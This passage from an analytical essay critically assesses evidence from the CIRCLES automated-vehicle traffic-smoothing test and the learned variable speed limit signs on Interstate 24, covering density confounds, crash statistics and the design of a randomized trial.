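The direction fault could switch off the controller in the middle of a stop-and-go wave, where it was supposed to help. Westbound cars on this stretch also move north, so the first version of the software took a rise in GPS latitude from one reading to the next to mean "westbound". When a car stood still in a wave, small GPS errors sometimes made the latitude appear to fall, and the software registered the car as having turned round. The final version compared the car's position with a map of the westbound road and took a vote over the last ten comparisons.

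On Thursday the planner's server responded slowly or not at all because the database query it relied on had come to require much more computation. For Friday, the team ran the query at fixed intervals and stored the result, which made responses more than 100 times faster. When the server did not respond, the deployed policy had little information beyond the car's own recent motion.

Drivers also had to switch the controller on. According to Lee and colleagues, it was active 38 percent of the time on Wednesday and 78 percent on Thursday. They attribute the rise to drivers getting used to the system and to more reliable delivery of traffic information on Thursday. The second reason is hard to reconcile with the schedule, which puts the server failure on Thursday.

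Few of the cars on the road were under learned control at any moment. The AVs account for about 1 percent of the week's camera data, almost all of it from four of the five mornings and about three of the four hours recorded each morning, so they made up roughly 1.7 percent of traffic while they were out. The controller was on 38 to 78 percent of the time, so one car in every 80 to 160 was actively smoothing traffic. The simulations that the team used to choose the controller had one smoothing car in every 25.

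### What the cameras recorded

The team chose this highway because of I-24 MOTION, a traffic measurement system that began operating at the time of the test. It has 276 cameras on poles 34 to 41 metres high along 4.2 miles of road. Software detects each vehicle in the video, draws a three-dimensional box around it, classifies it by type, such as sedan or truck, and tracks it from one camera to the next.

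The tracking is split across ten servers that don't share vehicle identities, so a car that drives the whole section leaves at least ten separate tracks. Bridges break the tracks up further. A second program joins the pieces where it can and smooths them so that the accelerations are physically possible. The data for the five mornings, from 6 to 10 a.m., contain about 3 million tracks, with an average length of 311 metres, and take up more than 200 gigabytes.

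The researchers did not measure the surrounding cars' fuel use directly but calculated it from their movement, which the cameras recorded. For each data point, they put the vehicle's class, speed, acceleration and the slope of the road into the simplified fuel models also used in the training reward. Lee and colleagues report that these models stay within 4 percent of detailed engine simulations on standard test drives on flat roads, which is accurate enough to compare broad driving styles. But the models are designed to favour steady driving, so calculations with them will tend to give lower fuel use for smoother traffic.

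### Traffic behind the automated cars

Jang and colleagues compared traffic at different distances behind the AVs. They could not know how the same traffic would have moved without the AVs, and they judged that traffic varied too much from day to day to compare days. For every vehicle between 7 and 9 a.m. on Wednesday, Thursday and Friday, they calculated the distance to the nearest AV ahead with its controller switched on. They then grouped the data by that distance into 50-metre bins, each with over 2.5 million data points.

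The average and standard deviation of speed increased with distance from the AV, as did the average and spread of fuel burned per second. The researchers expected lower speeds close behind an AV, because it opens its gap by driving more slowly. They consider the smaller variation in speed there a more important sign that waves were weaker.

A second analysis looked at speed and acceleration together on Friday between 7 and 8 a.m., using one data point in a thousand. The researchers kept only speeds below 23 metres per second, to leave out free-flowing traffic. They measured how widely the points scatter by the determinant of the covariance matrix, which is

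(variance of speed) × (variance of acceleration) × (1 − r²)

where r is the correlation between speed and acceleration. It was 10.23 for vehicles up to 300 metres behind an AV and 14.40 for those between 300 and 600 metres behind.

The determinant is 29 percent lower near the AV. Because it multiplies two variances, the area that the points cover is proportional to its square root, which is 16 percent smaller. If speed and acceleration contributed equally, the standard deviation of each was about 8 percent lower. We can't tell from the determinant alone whether they did or whether one of them hardly changed.

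The difference is too large to be sampling noise. Each group contains roughly 2,000 sampled points, and for bell-shaped data of that size, chance would move the determinant by 4 or 5 percent. But the points all come from one hour of one morning, so they reflect the same few waves. If an AV happened to be behind a weak wave rather than a strong one, the large sample would not correct for that.

Jang and colleagues also compare whole days, despite their own warning about such comparisons. Tuesday serves as the day without AVs, although eight were driving. Speeds that day clustered around 10 and 30 metres per second, as expected when traffic alternates between crawling and free flow. On Friday the clusters were less distinct, and the region containing 99 percent of the points was smaller. Jang and colleagues note that Tuesday's bad weather may have affected the data.

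Their description of Friday's speeds is also inconsistent. In the text, they write that speeds varied less on Friday than on Monday or Tuesday, but in the caption to Friday's chart they write that the standard deviation tends to be higher. Smoother traffic could fill the range between the clusters and still vary less overall, but it could not both raise and lower the standard deviation. For example, if half the cars drive at 10 metres per second and half at 30, the standard deviation is 10, whereas speeds spread evenly between 10 and 30 have a standard deviation of 5.8.

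### Slow traffic is closer to an automated car

The comparison by distance to the nearest AV would produce much the same result even if the AVs had no effect, because cars drive closer together in slow traffic and the nearest AV is therefore closer too.

If 2 percent of the cars in a lane are AVs and traffic moves at 10 metres per second, each driver with the CIRCLES constants takes up 19.4 metres of lane, including the car, so the AVs are on average 970 metres apart. At 30 metres per second, each driver takes up about 63 metres, and the AVs are more than 3 kilometres apart. A vehicle within 300 metres of an AV is therefore much more likely to be in congestion than a vehicle far behind one.

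This alone can make both the average speed and its variation rise with distance. Take the two clusters from Tuesday, at 10 and 30 metres per second, and suppose that nobody's driving changes:

| | Share at 10 m/s | Share at 30 m/s | Average speed | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close behind an AV | 90% | 10% | 12 m/s | 6.0 m/s |
| Far behind an AV | 70% | 30% | 16 m/s | 9.2 m/s |

Fast cars also burn more fuel per second. The analysis of speeds below 23 metres per second partly answers this objection by removing the fast cluster. But the same problem remains within the slow cluster, where traffic at 5 metres per second is denser than traffic at 15.

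Lanes may have a similar effect. No AV was assigned to lane 1, so if speeds differed between lanes, the cars in lane 1 would differ from the cars behind AVs whatever the controller did. If drivers turned the controller off in rough traffic and on again in calm traffic, engaged AVs would also appear to calm the road, even if the controller had no effect.

Lower fuel use per second also doesn't mean less fuel for the trip. For example, a car burning 0.8 grams per second at 10 metres per second would use 80 grams per kilometre, but one burning 1.2 grams per second at 20 metres per second would use 60. Since speed was lower near the AVs, fuel use per kilometre could have risen there even though fuel use per second fell.

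Lee and colleagues used the better measure, the fuel that all vehicles burned per metre travelled in each 200-metre stretch of highway over each 10-second interval. Their maps of Wednesday and Thursday show the waves moving backwards through the traffic and the extra fuel that cars burn inside them. The maps also let the researchers follow single waves. Around 7 a.m. on Wednesday, two AVs with active controllers weakened a wave. It grew again as four AVs with inactive controllers passed through it, and then several active ones weakened it once more.

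This example is harder to explain by density, because the wave changed in step with the controllers. But it is a single wave that the researchers picked after seeing the data, and waves on this highway often merge and split without the controllers.

Their other example is weaker. At 8:25 on Wednesday, traffic burned a lot of fuel between kilometres 5.0 and 6.5, where every AV had its controller off, and Thursday had no such large region of high fuel use. The road climbs between kilometres 5 and 6, which raises fuel use on any day. Heavy traffic may also have led the drivers to switch off their controllers. Lee and colleagues conclude only that the AVs may have had some positive effect, and say they never expected so few cars to remove every wave.

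Jang and colleagues are similarly careful, calling their findings preliminary and saying that further analysis of such a large data set could change them. They believe in a smoothing effect mainly because the trends agree across several measures. That agreement would count for more if the measures were independent, but speed, speed variation, fuel per second and the scatter of speed and acceleration all depend on congestion, so one hidden difference in congestion could change them all together.

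Two other tests give better reasons to think that the effect may be real. In the Arizona ring experiment, a controlled car smoothed human driving, and waves returned when control stopped. The CIRCLES test with a single car in one lane of this highway also found weaker oscillations around it. The 100-car test leaves open whether the learned policy smoothed traffic when one car in 100 was engaged, and by how much. The paper on that test gives no percentage for fuel saved on the road, and the 9 percent in its conclusion comes from simulation.

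The existing data could support stronger tests. An AV affects mainly the cars behind it, so one could compare the cars just behind an engaged AV with those just ahead of it, which are in the same lane and nearly the same congestion. One could also repeat the distance analysis with randomly chosen human-driven cars in place of the AVs. If speed variation also rises with distance from those cars, the pattern comes from density. A third test could use data from Monday, when more than 80 of the same cars were driving on stock ACC. A similar pattern then would mean that the learned network added little to the factory system.

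### Learned speed limits on the same highway

A learned policy has controlled traffic on this stretch of road for much longer than a week, but through speed limit signs. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe a policy that has set speed limits since 8 March 2024 on 67 overhead signs along 17 miles of Interstate 24, including the whole section with the cameras. It made about 34 million decisions in the first six months.

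Each sign is a separate agent, and all the signs share one neural network. Every 30 seconds, a sign receives the traffic speed and occupancy (the share of time a vehicle is over the sensor) from two roadside radar stations, along with the limit just selected for the next sign downstream. It then selects a limit of 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 miles per hour. The selections start with the sign furthest downstream and move upstream, so that limits can fall step by step as drivers approach a queue.

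The researchers trained the policy with a multi-agent version of PPO on a simulated 7-mile road with eight signs. The reward encouraged high speed limits when the road was clear and discouraged high limits in congestion and abrupt drops between signs. The researchers assumed that only 5 percent of drivers would obey the limits, though cars that obey also slow those behind them.

Rules outside the network guarantee some of this behaviour. Before the network chooses, the software removes any limit more than 10 miles per hour above that of the next sign downstream. Afterwards, it can replace a limit that is too far from the actual traffic speed, exceeds the legal maximum, or makes a single sign show a higher limit than both its neighbours. Zhang and colleagues report that the signs showed the network's choice unchanged up to 98 percent of the time. That figure covers westbound signs with the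 usual 70-mile-per-hour maximum over the whole day, most of which needs no reduced limit. In the peak hours, it was 93 percent westbound and 86.5 percent eastbound.

The highway's operators require the signs to show speeds close to the current traffic speed, so that drivers can understand them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this prevents more ambitious designs for dissolving waves. The signs warn drivers about slow traffic, and the researchers judge them by warnings and crashes. They cite a Dutch system that did try to dissolve waves. It used a hand-designed method based on traffic theory on 14 kilometres of highway and resolved nearly 80 percent of the waves for which it became active.

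The warnings can be compared fairly because, on 15 weekday mornings in June 2024, the researchers fed the same live data to the learned policy and to the rule-based program that had run the signs before. They recorded the older program's choices but did not display them. A warning counted as successful if a sign showed 30 to a driver who was about to drop below 30 before the next sign. The learned policy succeeded in 88.6 percent of cases and the older program in 74.4 percent, with nearly equal rates of false warnings (1.6 and 1.7 percent). The learned policy also reacted to unexpected congestion in under a minute on average, while the older program took 2.15 minutes.

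Evaluating a controller with the same sensor data it receives as input can overstate its performance. Zhang and colleagues measured a success rate of 98.0 percent when they scored the policy with its own radar data, but 88.6 percent when they used finer camera data. The radar averages over lanes and time, so it misses some of the slow traffic.

The crash results are less convincing. The researchers compared crashes in the year before the signs went live on 20 June 2023 with crashes in the year after. They separated crashes near signs showing reduced limits from those near signs showing the maximum. For the earlier year, they ran old radar data through the algorithm to work out what the signs would have shown.

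| Crashes per month | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced limit on the nearest sign | 18.4 | 15.8 | −14% |
| Maximum limit on the nearest sign | 23.6 | 26.5 | +12% |
| Sum of the two | 42.0 | 42.3 | +1% |
| Secondary crashes, caused by an earlier one | 7.2 | 3.6 | −50% |

Zhang and colleagues summarize this as a 26 percent lower crash rate. They appear to have added the 14 percent fall near active signs to the 12 percent rise elsewhere, assuming that crashes near the signs would otherwise have risen as much. Total crashes hardly changed, while traffic grew by 6.6 percent, so crashes per vehicle fell by about 5 percent.

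Chance could also explain the 14 percent drop. The two rates amount to about 221 and 190 crashes a year, and the difference of 31 is one and a half times its standard error of about 20. The fall in secondary crashes, from about 86 to 43 a year, is nearly four times its standard error, which is too large to plausibly be chance.

That cause need not be the learned policy, which controlled the signs for only about the last three and a half months of the year after. The older program controlled them before that, and the researchers pooled the two periods to get enough crashes. Their data are therefore evidence about the effect of having variable limits on this road, but provide little evidence on whether a learned policy prevents more crashes than simple rules.

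### What a convincing trial would need

Neither deployment was planned to alternate between the learned controller and something else, which would do the most to show what the controller achieves. In such a trial, the same AVs would drive the same routes in the same lanes every morning, with the learned controller on some mornings and stock ACC on others, chosen at random. The drivers would not need to know which was running. Any difference would then be due to the network and not to the lane assignments, the extra cars or the ACC. To learn whether the AVs help at all, the trial would also need mornings when people drove them by hand.

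Switching only between mornings is safer than switching several times within one, which would cost less but let the effects of one period spill into the next. A wave that moves upstream at 10 to 20 kilometres per hour takes 20 to 40 minutes to cross the camera section. The researchers would have to discard that much data after each switch, from a morning peak that lasts two hours in the analysis by Jang and colleagues.

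The number of mornings depends on how much fuel per mile varies from day to day (σ) and on the size of the saving (Δ). To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the saving, at the usual 5 percent significance level, each group needs about

15.7 × (σ/Δ)² mornings.

If fuel per mile varies by 6 percent between mornings, a trial would need 23 mornings per group to detect a saving of 5 percent. Detecting a saving of 2 percent would take 141 mornings per group, or more than a year of weekdays in total. A small saving is plausible, because even perfect smoothing of every passenger car on this highway would save only about 10 to 14 percent on average. Adjusting for weather and the number of cars entering the road could shorten the trial. If that halved the variation between mornings, 36 mornings per group would be enough to detect a saving of 2 percent. The CIRCLES test had three mornings of learned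 control, with software changes between them and a server failure on one.

The outcome should be a total for the whole corridor, such as fuel per vehicle-mile and travel time for all vehicles, including those in lanes without AVs. Measurement has to extend upstream of the cameras and onto the ramps, or a controller could appear to save fuel by keeping the queue outside the measured area. The researchers should finalize the software and the measure of success before the first morning, and keep the signs' algorithm the same throughout, since the variable speed limits now affect the same traffic.

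Such a trial would be expensive for cars, which need drivers, training and a parking lot full of equipment. It would cost very little for the signs, because they are already in place and both programs already run on live data. The operators could alternate the two programs weekly for a year, which would compare the learned policy with the rule-based one on the same road and in the same seasons.
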